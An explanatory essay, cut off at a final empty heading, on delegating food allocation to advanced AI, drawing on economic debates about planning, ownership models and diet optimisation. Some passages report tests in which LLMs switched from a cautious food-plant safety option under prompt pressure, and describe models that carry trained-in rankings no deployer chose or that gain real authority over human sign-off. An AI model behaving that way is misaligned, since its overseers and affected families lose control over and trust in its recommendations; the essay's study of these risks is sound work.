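# Delegating food and other large-scale allocation decisions to advanced AI: objectives, control and concentration of power

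## What is being delegated, and who decides now

A food system is the chain of people, firms and public bodies that grow, store, trade, process and distribute food. They make allocation decisions, which determine who gets scarce resources such as land, water, grain, money or places in a programme. Software already helps with some of these decisions by forecasting harvests, planning lorry routes and scoring households for benefits. Some AI developers expect far more from advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the analysis and planning that skilled people do. A government or an aid agency could let such a system make choices that officials, traders and families make now.

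Whether that would be wise depends partly on how good the system is, but also on its objective (the quantity or rule by which it ranks possible allocations), who chose that objective, and whether anyone could take the decision back. These matters are hard to discuss in general terms because a food system has no single decision-maker whom an AI could replace.

### One sack of maize

In a country with many small farms and a state grain board, the decisions that produce a 50-kilogram sack of maize begin months before harvest. A farming household decides how much land to plant with maize and whether to buy hybrid seed, within limits that others set. A landlord, chief or land registry determines which plots it may use, an irrigation authority rations the water, a bank or input dealer grants or refuses credit, and a ministry decides who receives fertiliser vouchers. Prices also strongly influence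 the household's choices, so if fertiliser costs twice as much as last year, nobody has to order the household to use less.

After the harvest the household decides how much maize to eat and how much to sell, and it often sells early, when maize is cheap, to repay debts. A private trader makes an offer, and the grain board may make another at a price that ministers set before the season. The ministers' decision then determines both what the farmer earns and how full the public stores are. The buyer decides when to release the grain. A trader holds it if the expected rise in price covers storage and spoilage, while the manager of a public reserve follows a rule or a minister's instruction. Trading firms send grain to the buyers who pay most, across a border if the law allows it. Ministries can overrule them with an export ban, which raises prices for families in the importing country, who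 have no vote in the country that imposed it.

Most people make the final decision themselves when they buy the food their income allows. For poorer households, a legislature sets the budget for cash transfers, ration cards or school meals, and a ministry sets the conditions. Where a state cannot or will not feed people, donor governments decide how much money to give, an agency such as the World Food Programme chooses districts and ration sizes, and a village committee often helps decide who is on the list of recipients. These lists can leave out people who qualify (exclusion error) or include people who do not (inclusion error).

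So dozens of people and many prices affect where one sack goes, and some are easier to bypass than others. A farmer can turn down one trader and look for another, but a family that loses its ration card has no other ministry to apply to.

### Why food is unlike most goods

People cannot postpone eating. A family can wait to buy a bicycle until an appeal succeeds or a computer fault is fixed, but no later payment makes up for three months without rations, least of all for a small child. An error rate that would be tolerable in most public services may therefore be intolerable in food allocation, unless a fallback provides food within days.

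Harvests are also seasonal. Farmers plant before anyone knows what the rainfall or the price will be, and in many places one main harvest has to last until the next. A reserve that sells too much in the first months has little left for the lean season. Seasonality also makes learning slow, because a human or AI planner that tries a new planting rule may get one result a year, and that result also depends on the year's weather.

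People often go hungry because they lack money or access, even when food is available. There may be maize in the market of a town whose labourers have lost their wages, or across a front line from the people who need it. The sack in the example holds roughly 180,000 kilocalories, about twelve weeks of energy for one adult, but that figure doesn't determine which adult gets it. Better seed or cheaper transport lowers prices and helps many people, but not a family with no income. A system that sent grain wherever it fetched the best price would send it away from that family. A system could therefore be excellent at increasing production and still do harm when deciding who eats.

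### How much is handed over, and to whom

The degree of delegation runs from a forecast to a decision that no person reviews.

| Degree of delegation | Food example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| The system forecasts | It estimates each district's maize harvest from satellite images | Officials decide whether to import and how much |
| The system recommends | It ranks districts for the release of reserve grain | Officials choose the districts, with the ranking before them |
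| The system decides subject to sign-off | It draws up the list of families for a cash transfer | An officer approves or rejects the list |
| The system decides alone | It resets the reserve's selling price every morning | Staff see the price afterwards and may change the rule |

The same software can belong in different rows, depending on the rules for its use. If a relief fund pays out automatically once a drought forecast crosses a threshold, the forecast is in effect the decision, even if its makers still describe it as information.

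The degree of delegation also does not determine who is in charge. Being in charge can mean setting the objective, operating the system from day to day, or being able to stop or replace it. In a ration programme, a ministry might set the objective (say, reaching the poorest fifth of households), a contractor might run the software, and a court, parliament or donor might be able to end the arrangement. An aid agency that builds and runs its own tool may hold all of these powers, and then nobody outside can easily correct a bad objective. There may also be nobody who can stop the system in practice. For example, a ministry may have the legal right to cancel a contract but no longer employ anyone who can draw up the ration lists by hand.

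### Why a signature may decide very little

Suppose an officer nominally decides whether to remove 600 families from a ration list, and has an eight-hour day to do it, or 48 seconds per family. She sees the system's reasons but has no other file to check them against, and she must justify her decision only if she refuses a removal.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual influence over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. In *Behavioural feasible set*, a draft from the Bank for International Settlements, Park (2026) applies this distinction to commercial AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal authority.

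Park also considers the vendor, which trains the model towards certain values. The organisation that buys access writes prompts and designs workflows, and its staff ask the questions and judge the answers. The organisation and its staff can adjust their own part but cannot undo the training. In what Park calls stacked delegation, the buyer delegates judgement to a system whose limits the vendor has set.

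The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let p₀ be the probability that a model recommends its favoured option when the question is neutral. Prompts and context can shift the recommendations to a new distribution p, but only so far:

D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and κ is the room for movement that the vendor's training leaves. The recommendations inside this limit are the behavioural feasible set. To make the model switch to the other option, the user has to bring the probability down to one half, which requires

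κ ≥ ½ ln(½ / p₀) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − p₀)).

The requirement is about 0.51 nats (the unit of the measure) if the model favours an option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. A strong default is therefore much harder to change than a mild one.

Park tested this with 20 short business dilemmas, each worded neutrally and then with pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing while it monitors the contamination, or halt production to find the source. Each model answered every version 50 times, and Park counted how often pressure shifted the majority of its answers from the cautious option to the other. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B switched in 20 of 30 eligible cases before the training that instils such values, and in 5 of 57 after it. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini switched in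 15 of 60 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. Neither GPT-5 mini nor Claude Haiku 4.5 switched on the physical safety dilemmas, which include the food plant.

Many readers will welcome that last result. All three pressures favoured the company's interest over caution, and the public may well want a system in a food plant to resist them. The models were small, the cases were invented and no manager took part, so the study shows limits on what a system will recommend but not how often people follow its recommendations. Park gives too little attention to the difference between GPT and Claude under pressure. Both chose the cautious option every time under neutral wording, yet one switched fifteen times as often as the other under pressure. A food ministry would therefore have to test a system under pressure, because its ordinary answers would not show how much its recommendations could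 change.

In a second task, which bears more directly on allocation, Park asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups with competing claims on a company. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. The trained version put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Some may prefer the second ordering, but no organisation that deploys the model chose it. A ministry that asks a similar system to weigh growers against urban consumers could likewise adopt an ordering that no contract specifies.

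### What AI executives have proposed

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, considers a distant stage at which AI does nearly everything so cheaply that human work has little economic value. He thinks the present economic arrangement would then stop making sense. He suggests that a large universal basic income might be a small part of the answer. Another possibility is an economy of AI systems that "give out resources" to people based on what the systems judge worth rewarding, with that judgement ultimately derived from human values. He adds that every option has many possible problems, that only experiment could show which make sense, and that exploitative or dystopian outcomes are possible.

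This is a one-sentence speculation, not a plan. But it goes further than the last row of the table above, because the systems would also work out what counts as deserving. The essay does not say whose values that judgement would start from, or who people could complain to.

Amodei is more definite and more cautious about economic policy. He notes that several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year when human planners set a few important policies, such as support for exports, and he finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or beat that. He also doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, and thinks governments should not turn their economic policy over to such a planner even if it could. The two positions are compatible if the AI sets a few policies and leaves the rest to markets. The essay does not specify how much a human minister would still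 decide. Its paragraph on food security covers better crops and more efficient supply chains, but not who gets the food.

Amodei's later essays neither repeat nor withdraw the idea of AI systems giving out resources. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called for progressive taxation and hoped that AI would eventually help "restructure markets in ways that work for everyone". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he recommended wage insurance, long-term income support and universal capital accounts, all of which legislatures would control. That essay also warns against entrusting AI fully to either governments or companies.

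In November 2026, the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a common view inside Anthropic that people should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up, reports that Amodei opposes handing over governance and regards automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as a separate question to be answered case by case. Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) presents this reply alongside the 2024 passage and reports that Amodei pointed to another part of that essay, where AI helps citizens pool their opinions and find agreement without deciding for them.

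The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the attempt to replace human labour, so democratic control of the result comes late. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #196* that Anthropic has no plan to hand over power because it has no plan at all.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance is clear enough for developing a cancer drug, but food allocation can involve both. Planning lorry routes to forty districts is a task. If there is only enough grain for thirty, planning the routes also means choosing which ten go short, which is governing in the ordinary sense of the word.

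### Who decides what people may consume

Today most adults buy food with money from their own or a relative's work, and even if the wage is low, they need nobody's approval to spend it. If labour came to earn very little, someone would have to decide how large a claim on food each person has. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals for universal redistribution after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Amodei's suggestions alone differ a good deal in who would decide. Under a basic income, legislators set the sum and the household chooses the food. A capital account gives the household property, which a later government would find harder to take back than a benefit. If AI systems decide how to reward people, two neighbours may get different amounts for reasons that neither can check.

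Amodei himself worries about the loss of bargaining power. He argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population, and that the bargain may fail once that need ends. His June essay proposes one partial remedy, a right for anyone facing adverse government action to use AI at least as capable as the government's. That could help a family contest its removal from a ration list, if an official or court still had the power to reinstate it.

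The 2024 essay also discusses people who refuse the benefits of AI, and Amodei does not think it ethical to coerce them. People can refuse a medicine or a gadget, but they can refuse a system that supplies their food only if they have land, savings or another supplier.

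## Could one AI system know enough to plan?

Amodei doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any central authority could, in the socialist calculation debate. They first asked whether a state that owned all farms, mines and factories could put them to good use. Since the 1930s, defenders of planning have answered that better computers would make it possible, as Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) recounts, and AI has revived that argument.

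The arguments are easier to judge by applying them to a single decision. Suppose a region has 100 farming districts that can grow maize, groundnuts or cotton. Before the rains, farmers currently decide field by field how much land to give to maize, based on prices and what their own land can grow. An AI system could make that decision for all of them if it knew enough.

### Prices for things nobody sells

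In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) accepted that people under socialism could swap their rations, so prices for goods such as beer and cigars would still form. He objected that production goods, such as land, machines and raw materials, would have no prices if the state owned all of them, because nobody would buy or sell them.

A planning authority can see without calculation that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and it can decide whether it prefers the wine to 500 hectolitres of oil. Mises thought the hard part was then finding the most economical way to produce what it chose. The maize region could grow the same 200,000 tonnes on a lot of land with little fertiliser, or on less land with more fertiliser, diesel and tractor time. The first plan uses land that could have grown cotton, and the second uses fuel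 that could have run the irrigation pumps. With prices, a clerk can quickly add up the cost of each plan. Without them, the planners have only two lists of hectares, litres and hours, and no way to tell which plan is more economical.

Mises allowed two exceptions. A family can run its household without prices because one person can follow the whole process. State and municipal enterprises can also keep proper accounts as long as they operate within a market economy, because they can use its prices. A maize planner in an otherwise market-based economy resembles those enterprises, because it can look up what urea and diesel cost. Mises's argument therefore applies much more strongly to replacing input markets altogether than to planning one crop. This second exception weakens as the planner grows. If one system places most of a country's fertiliser orders, the price mostly reflects its own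 orders, and the planner can learn little from it about what other users would have done with the fertiliser.

### Solving the equations

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could set their own prices. The Italian economist Enrico Barone had already shown, in 1908, that a planner with complete data could describe efficient production with a set of equations and get prices by solving them, though he thought nobody could do so in practice. Lange proposed to find the prices by trial and error. A planning board announces a price for each input. Managers take the prices as given, choose the cheapest method and expand output until the last unit costs as much as it sells for. The board then raises the price of whatever runs short and lowers the price of whatever piles up. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes the economist Robert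 Heilbroner, who recalled that fifty years earlier people thought Lange had won, because a board apparently needed only to watch its warehouse stocks. By 1990 Heilbroner had concluded that Mises was right.

In the maize region, a board would set prices for fertiliser, water and maize, and farmers would still choose what to plant. The board could tell from fertiliser stocks within weeks whether the fertiliser price was too low, but it would have to wait until after the harvest to judge the maize price from maize stocks, so each correction to that price would take a year.

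In 1967 Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second.

Computing power is the issue here, and estimates of what it can do have changed enormously. The 1990 foreword to Mises's essay repeats a quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that even computers would need 30,000 years to work out a fully detailed and consistent plan for one year. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, report a projection by the computer scientist Paul Cockshott that a modern supercomputer could calculate a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. Cockshott extrapolated from test economies with few variables, so the figure depends on how solving time grows with the number of products. Ten times as many products take roughly a thousand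 times as long with the standard method, but little more than ten times as long with Cockshott's. Dapprich and Greenwood, who think planning may be feasible, concede that the plans in their preferred model give totals for whole sectors, not instructions for a particular firm in a particular place. Adding that detail would make the calculation much harder.

A planting plan for 100 districts is tiny by comparison. An ordinary laptop could calculate the best split between maize, groundnuts and cotton from the yield of each crop on each field, with and without fertiliser, and the value of each harvest, but nobody has those numbers.

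### What a planning office cannot look up

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no single mind ever has all the information relevant to allocation. If one did, he conceded, allocation would be a problem of pure logic. Experts can gather scientific knowledge, but people also have local knowledge of what Hayek called the "particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a spare stock or a ship about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. In the maize region, a farmer knows that her lower field floods in a wet January, that her neighbour's ox is lame and that her sons will be away at planting time, while the district's figures show only three hectares of arable land.

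Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". That person still needs information about what is happening elsewhere, and he gets it from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users buy less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. If a fertiliser plant abroad shuts down and fertiliser becomes more expensive, a maize farmer with plenty of cattle manure barely changes her plans, while another with poor soil switches some land to groundnuts. Both responses are sensible, and neither requires a central office to know about each farm's manure or soil. Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a study guide, mentions a claim by some economists that central planning failed worst in agriculture. Hayek's reasoning would explain this, because fields differ from one another more than factory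 floors do, and the best way to farm them changes with the weather.

Hayek's argument combines two claims, and AI affects them differently. The first is that local knowledge exists but is hard to communicate. Cheap phones, satellites and software that understands a farmer's spoken report could transmit much of it. The second is that some knowledge does not exist until people trade. A farmer may not know the lowest rent she would accept for her field until a neighbour makes an offer, so no survey could have collected the figure beforehand. Boettke and Candela rely on this second claim in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023) to argue that better computation cannot replace the discovery that takes place in competitive markets.

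Hayek also doubted that Lange's managers would be honest. Jacek Kochanowicz, who wrote the 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, summarises the criticism: the board would need an army of controllers to check the managers' calculations, and it is unclear what would stop them from cheating. A district that receives fertiliser according to its reported needs has a reason to exaggerate them. Faster computing doesn't help with this, although better monitoring might. Satellite images can show how much maize a district planted, but not how hard the farmers tried.

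### When knowledge can travel to headquarters

Hayek thought local knowledge could never be moved. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, treat this as a technological limit that AI could change. Their model comes from the theory of the firm and concerns who should own assets. Contracts cannot cover every event, so an asset's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. In the model, two local managers deal with one headquarters. The paper's examples are cafés and repair technicians, but the managers could also run two maize districts, with land and water as the assets and a regional office as the headquarters.

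The parties first agree who will own the assets. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning which fields suit which seed. Finally, they produce and divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join one at a time. A manager who could do well alone therefore gets a larger share, and the share she expects determines how much effort she makes.

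The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is at least 1. A manager's extra effort is worth λ times as much when the assets of both districts work together under headquarters. Sharing canal water or staggering the use of tractors would raise λ. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of her effort, between 0 and 1, that a manager who owns her land could obtain without headquarters. A district with its own wells and several rival buyers has a high α.

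Let v be the value of a little more effort when a manager works with headquarters and only her own district's assets are in use, and let G be its value when everyone cooperates. The three parties can join in six orders. In three of them the manager arrives before headquarters and must rely on herself, because the two managers cannot team up without it. In one she finds only headquarters there, and in the other two she completes the group. Her incentive to make more effort is therefore

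central ownership: G/3 + λv/6

local ownership: G/3 + v/6 + αv/2

Central ownership removes the last term, since a manager without land can produce nothing alone. But it also lets headquarters bring both districts' assets to a deal with either manager, which multiplies v by λ. The first line is larger than the second when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the assets, so this condition is enough for central ownership to create more value. With α = 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed 1.6, so joint direction must raise the productivity of a manager's effort by more than 60%. Below that threshold, central ownership could still create more value if headquarters' effort matters a great deal.

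Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge by supposing that each district's land is useless without knowledge that only its manager has and that nobody can take from her. Even if headquarters owns the land in both districts, it cannot use one district's land when it deals with the other's manager, so that deal no longer produces the coordination gain. Headquarters then has the same incentive whoever owns the land, but the managers have a stronger incentive when they own it, so local ownership is better however large λ would otherwise have been.

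In the model, AI makes the knowledge transferable. Software can digitise old records, learn from traces of people's work the skills they cannot put into words, and find patterns that no person could list. If headquarters can acquire the knowledge together with the land, the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again.

### How large the coordination gain must be

A headquarters could receive every farmer's knowledge and still be unable to take it all into account. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N similar managers and a headquarters that can process at most K of their districts. Central ownership creates more value if

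λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The threshold is very sensitive to K, as some worked values show.

| Districts (N) | Districts that headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed, if α = 0.2 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.04 | 16.12 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.41 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.20 | 1.61 |

Suppose coordinating the region's planting made local effort 50% more valuable (λ = 1.5). With α = 0.2, a headquarters that can process half the districts falls well short of the threshold, but one that can process all of them passes it. If the farmers are more independent (α = 0.6), even a headquarters that can process all the districts falls just short. A better AI system can therefore shift the balance towards the centre, and a new road that brings in rival maize buyers can shift it back. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any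 industry, so their model shows the direction of AI's effect but not whether a real region has passed the threshold.

The factor N/K probably makes a weak headquarters look worse than it would be. In the model, a district that headquarters owns but cannot process adds nothing to a deal between headquarters and that district's manager. A real planning office would more likely tell such districts to plant as they thought best. That would lower the threshold for central ownership, but central ownership would also matter less, because farmers would still be making the decision.

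The model also leaves out much of what could go wrong. It assumes that everyone cooperates in the end under either form of ownership, so it compares incentives to prepare and learn, not the quality of planting plans. It does not account for a system that sends the wrong seed to 100 districts. It also assumes that the parties agree on the ownership arrangement at the start, whereas a government can take over land without the farmers' consent. Success is measured by the total value that the parties create and divide among themselves, so the result does not reflect the needs of a family too poor to buy maize. Nor does it reflect the aims of a headquarters that wants to punish a disobedient district, although a high K would be just as useful for that purpose.

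### Cookie shops and supermarkets

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mainly from American retail chains. In the 1980s head office at Mrs. Fields Cookies began using software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. These instructions relied on live forecasts of customer traffic. The co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the shop manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating restocking orders for each store and sharing live sales data with suppliers, while central managers chose what each store would stock.

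Retail as a whole also became more concentrated. The four largest firms' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Single-shop businesses' share of retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite other research showing that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger.

These cases show that a head office can make detailed decisions for many sites at once, even with technology far weaker than today's. They are weaker evidence about planting, because a cookie shop's till records every sale and a bad decision in the morning shows up by evening, whereas a maize field gives one result a year. Walmart also plans inside a market, as Mises's municipal enterprises did. It buys at market prices, and shoppers who dislike its plan can go elsewhere. Concentration doesn't prove that central decisions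 were better, because firms also grow by buying one another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves report that add-on purchases, in which a private-equity owner merges small firms into a larger one, rose from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. They claim only that the trends fit their theory.

### Discovery without rivals

In the model, knowledge already exists and might be transferred. Boettke and Candela object that a planner must also find out which technically possible methods are worth using, and that only profit and loss on privately owned capital can show this. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that an optimising program can pick out the economical methods from a long list of possible ones. The program also yields shadow prices, the gain from one more unit of each scarce input, which people making local decisions could use much as they use market prices. For example, a planning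 system could publish the shadow price of canal water in each district, and a farmer could use it to decide for herself whether her field was worth irrigating.

This reply succeeds for methods already on the list, but there is still disagreement about who adds new ones. In a market, a farmer tries a short-season maize variety on the corner of a field because she hopes to gain from it. A planner could order the same trial in ten districts, with proper comparisons, and might well learn faster. But it would test only ideas from the centre, unless farmers also had land and seed to try their own. Dapprich and Greenwood accept that the proposals they defend do not yet explain what would motivate people to innovate.

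*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies the objection to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It argues that these models compress patterns from data that markets produced, but lack opportunity costs, meaning what other people would have bid for the same resources, because only competitive bidding reveals them. Mises anticipated the point when he wrote that a socialist economy might live for a time on the memory of its market past, until conditions changed. A planting system trained on twenty years of maize prices would be in the same position if the maize market closed, but its data would stay current if farmers and traders kept trading alongside it. The preprint also analyses 127 AI firms from 2022 to 2024 and finds that dependence on a model provider helps predict whether a firm survives,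 but this does not test whether an AI could estimate opportunity costs.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that machine learning copes well with common situations but can fail in the "long tail" of rare ones, where people often generalise better from a few examples. They add that individual tastes may remain hard to predict. Local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, and distant controllers may react too slowly when milliseconds matter. Laws can require human oversight, and people may want a human to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to shrink as AI improves.

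For maize, some of these limits matter far more than others. Communication delays are irrelevant to a decision that farmers make once a season. Rare situations are a serious problem. For example, few records exist of years when a drought and a new pest arrive together, and a bad planting decision does the most harm in such years. Better models would help, but they could not supply the missing records.

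### Enough knowledge in the wrong hands

In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling distinguishes computation, which processes data, from economic calculation, which compares what people give up by using a resource one way rather than another. That comparison depends on what people care about. She quotes the scholar Stephen Phelan, who observed in 2020 that a human had always told the AI which outcomes matter.

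A maize system would need somebody to say how much cotton income a family would give up to be surer of eating in the lean season. But Kiesling does not show that buying and selling is the only way to find this out. Villagers could also rank their priorities at a meeting. She says herself that the distinction does not settle where the market should end and the state begin. Phelan's remark needs updating too, because Park's tests showed that a commercial model can come with a ranking of competing interests already trained into it.

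In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu grants for the sake of argument that an AI could do all the computation and data collection that markets do, but he would still worry about the concentration of power. He cites the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, arguing that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. A map of hidden stocks that helps a well-meaning planner send surplus maize to a hungry district would also help a hostile planner seize it. The arguments about whether a planner can know enough are not about this danger, and better knowledge makes some versions of it worse.

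Acemoglu adds that markets no longer guarantee dispersed knowledge either. Large companies develop the leading AI models, and he can easily imagine much of humanity getting its information from the same one. Suppose the maize region has no planner, but most of its farmers ask the same assistant what to plant. If it recommends maize to everyone, the price may collapse at harvest, or one disease may ruin most of the crop. This would be a correlated failure (many places failing at once because they rely on the same system), even though each farmer had formally decided for herself. Acemoglu concludes that governments may need to regulate to keep decisions dispersed.

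### Many agents in place of one planner

AI could also help allocate resources without any one system needing to know everything. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes linked digital markets in which AI agents trade on behalf of people and organisations. In one example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for different users. One gives way in return for virtual currency from the other, which it can then spend on something its user cares about more.

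In the maize region, each household could have an AI agent. The farmer tells hers about the flooding field and her absent sons, and it bids for canal water, seed and tractor hours and offers part of the coming harvest for sale. Many such bargains together determine how much maize is planted, and no office has to collect the facts behind them. This partly answers both of Hayek's claims, since local knowledge stays with the household and trading continues. The weak point is how well the agent knows its owner's preferences. If she doesn't know the lowest rent she would accept for her field until she hears an offer, her agent has to guess or keep asking her.

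Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which one strong agent did at least as well as a group of agents. The agents in those studies worked on a shared task. But farming households have separate and partly opposed interests, so a system that bargained for all of them would have to decide whose interests to put first.

Markets of AI agents have their own dangers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that trouble among agents could spill over into the human economy, just as automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010. They consider partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, but accept that a completely sealed market would be useless. A seed market could not be sealed at all, because farmers have to plant what their agents buy. If prices swung wildly in the week before the rains, some households could miss the planting date before anyone corrected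 the trades.

Better agents also tend to get better terms for their users. A cotton estate with an expensive agent could outbid or outbargain a smallholder for water even when her maize needed it more. Tomašev and colleagues hope that well-designed auctions could make allocation fairer. But before any auction, someone has to set how much currency each household's agent receives, which determines how much of the region's water and food the household can claim.

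## Choosing what the system should aim for

A system that knew every field and household in a country would still need an objective. The American mathematician George Dantzig met this problem in 1946–47 while trying to mechanise the US air force's planning. Dantzig (1990) recalls that he started from a model of how industries use one another's products and had to add an objective function "to drive the system". Without one, such a model shows which plans are possible but not which to choose. His work led to linear programming, which finds the best plan when the objective and the limits are all weighted sums, and one of the method's first tests concerned food.

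### The cheapest adequate diet

In the early 1940s experts recommended various low-cost diets, but nobody had calculated the lowest possible cost of adequate nutrition. The economist George Stigler set out to find it in *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945). He had the retail prices of 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements, and he narrowed down the foods by hand because no direct method existed. His diet cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices and consisted of 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of dried navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk.

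Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes Dantzig's account of how nine clerks with desk calculators applied his new method to Stigler's data in autumn 1947. They took about 120 person-days to find the true minimum, which was only 24 cents lower than Stigler's figure.

Stigler's diet includes a pound of flour and more than three-quarters of a pound of dried beans a day. He wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". The cheap diets that dieticians proposed cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste, variety, custom and the prestige of certain foods. Stigler still thought the minimum cost was worth knowing because it separates the cost of physical needs from the cost of everything else people want from food. A ministry that served his diet as a ration would be using his calculation for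 a purpose he rejected.

### A shadow price worked by hand

A case with two foods shows how the method works. A unit of flour costs 0.30 and provides 4 units of calories and 1 of protein. A unit of beans costs 0.60 and provides 3 of each. A person needs 24 units of calories and 12 of protein. Flour alone would cost 3.60, because it takes 12 units to supply the protein, and the person would get twice the calories needed. Beans alone would cost 4.80. The cheapest mix meets both requirements exactly:

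calories: 4 × flour + 3 × beans = 24

protein: flour + 3 × beans = 12

Subtracting the protein line from the calorie line gives 3 × flour = 12. The best mix is therefore 4 units of flour and 2.67 of beans, which costs 2.80.

If the protein requirement rises from 12 to 13, the best mix becomes 3.67 of flour and 3.11 of beans, and the cost rises by 0.167 (1/6), which is the shadow price of protein. The same method gives a shadow price of 0.033 (1/30) for calories. The requirements multiplied by their shadow prices add up to the whole cost of the diet, with 2.00 from protein (12 × 1/6) and 0.80 from calories (24 × 1/30).

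A planner can use these figures to judge a new offer without solving the whole problem again. A protein powder is worth buying at 0.10 per unit of protein but not at 0.20. An unfamiliar lentil with 2 units of calories and 2 of protein is worth buying at any price up to 0.40. But the figures hold only near the current plan. If the protein requirement were below 6, flour alone would meet it and protein's shadow price would be zero. The calculation also treats the requirements as fixed. Halving the protein minimum would cut the cost from 2.80 to 1.80, but the calculation would not show whether the saving left people malnourished.

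Shadow prices can identify nutrients, such as selenium, that a planner looking only at calories would have no reason to consider. Schneider (2022), in *Nationally representative estimates of the cost of adequate diets*, solved nearly 1.5 million such problems for 3,117 rural households in Malawi, where most people get the bulk of their energy from maize. The nutrients that made an adequate diet expensive were riboflavin, vitamin B12, copper and selenium. In a simulation that enriched maize with selenium through the soil, nearly every household could obtain an adequate diet from its local market, at about half the previous cost.

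The choice of standard makes an even larger difference to a budget. *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior* (Wallingford and Masters, 2025) gives World Bank figures for the global average daily cost of meeting three standards: $0.93 for enough energy from the cheapest starchy staple, $2.45 for adequate nutrients, and $3.56 for a diet that follows healthy-eating guidelines. At those averages, a million dollars a day would feed about 1,075,000 people to the lowest standard, 408,000 to the middle one or 281,000 to the highest. A system that counted only the number of people fed would always favour the starchy staple.

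### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

Dantzig later tried linear programming on himself. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight, so he gave a computer data on more than 500 foods, capped his intake at 1,500 calories a day and asked for the diet that would make him feel fullest. He used the weight of each food minus its water as a measurable stand-in for fullness. The first menu was odd but edible, except for 500 gallons of vinegar, which his data listed as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and spat it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt because most people had the sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the bouillon at three cubes, and the computer recommended two pounds of bran. After he capped that too, it recommended two pounds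 of molasses. His wife Anne then took over the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

Each correction worked only because someone who knew what people can reasonably eat checked the diet before it was served. Later versions of the diet problem include many of the missing limits from the start. Wallingford and Masters use 21 minimums and 16 maximums, and their cheapest diet for a woman in Boston combines 11 familiar foods for $2.88 a day. Their students still asked for limits on cooking time and for rules to respect halal, kosher and vegetarian diets. The diets had improved mainly because people had specified more of what mattered, since a better solver without those limits would only have recommended the vinegar sooner.

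### The soil that nobody counted

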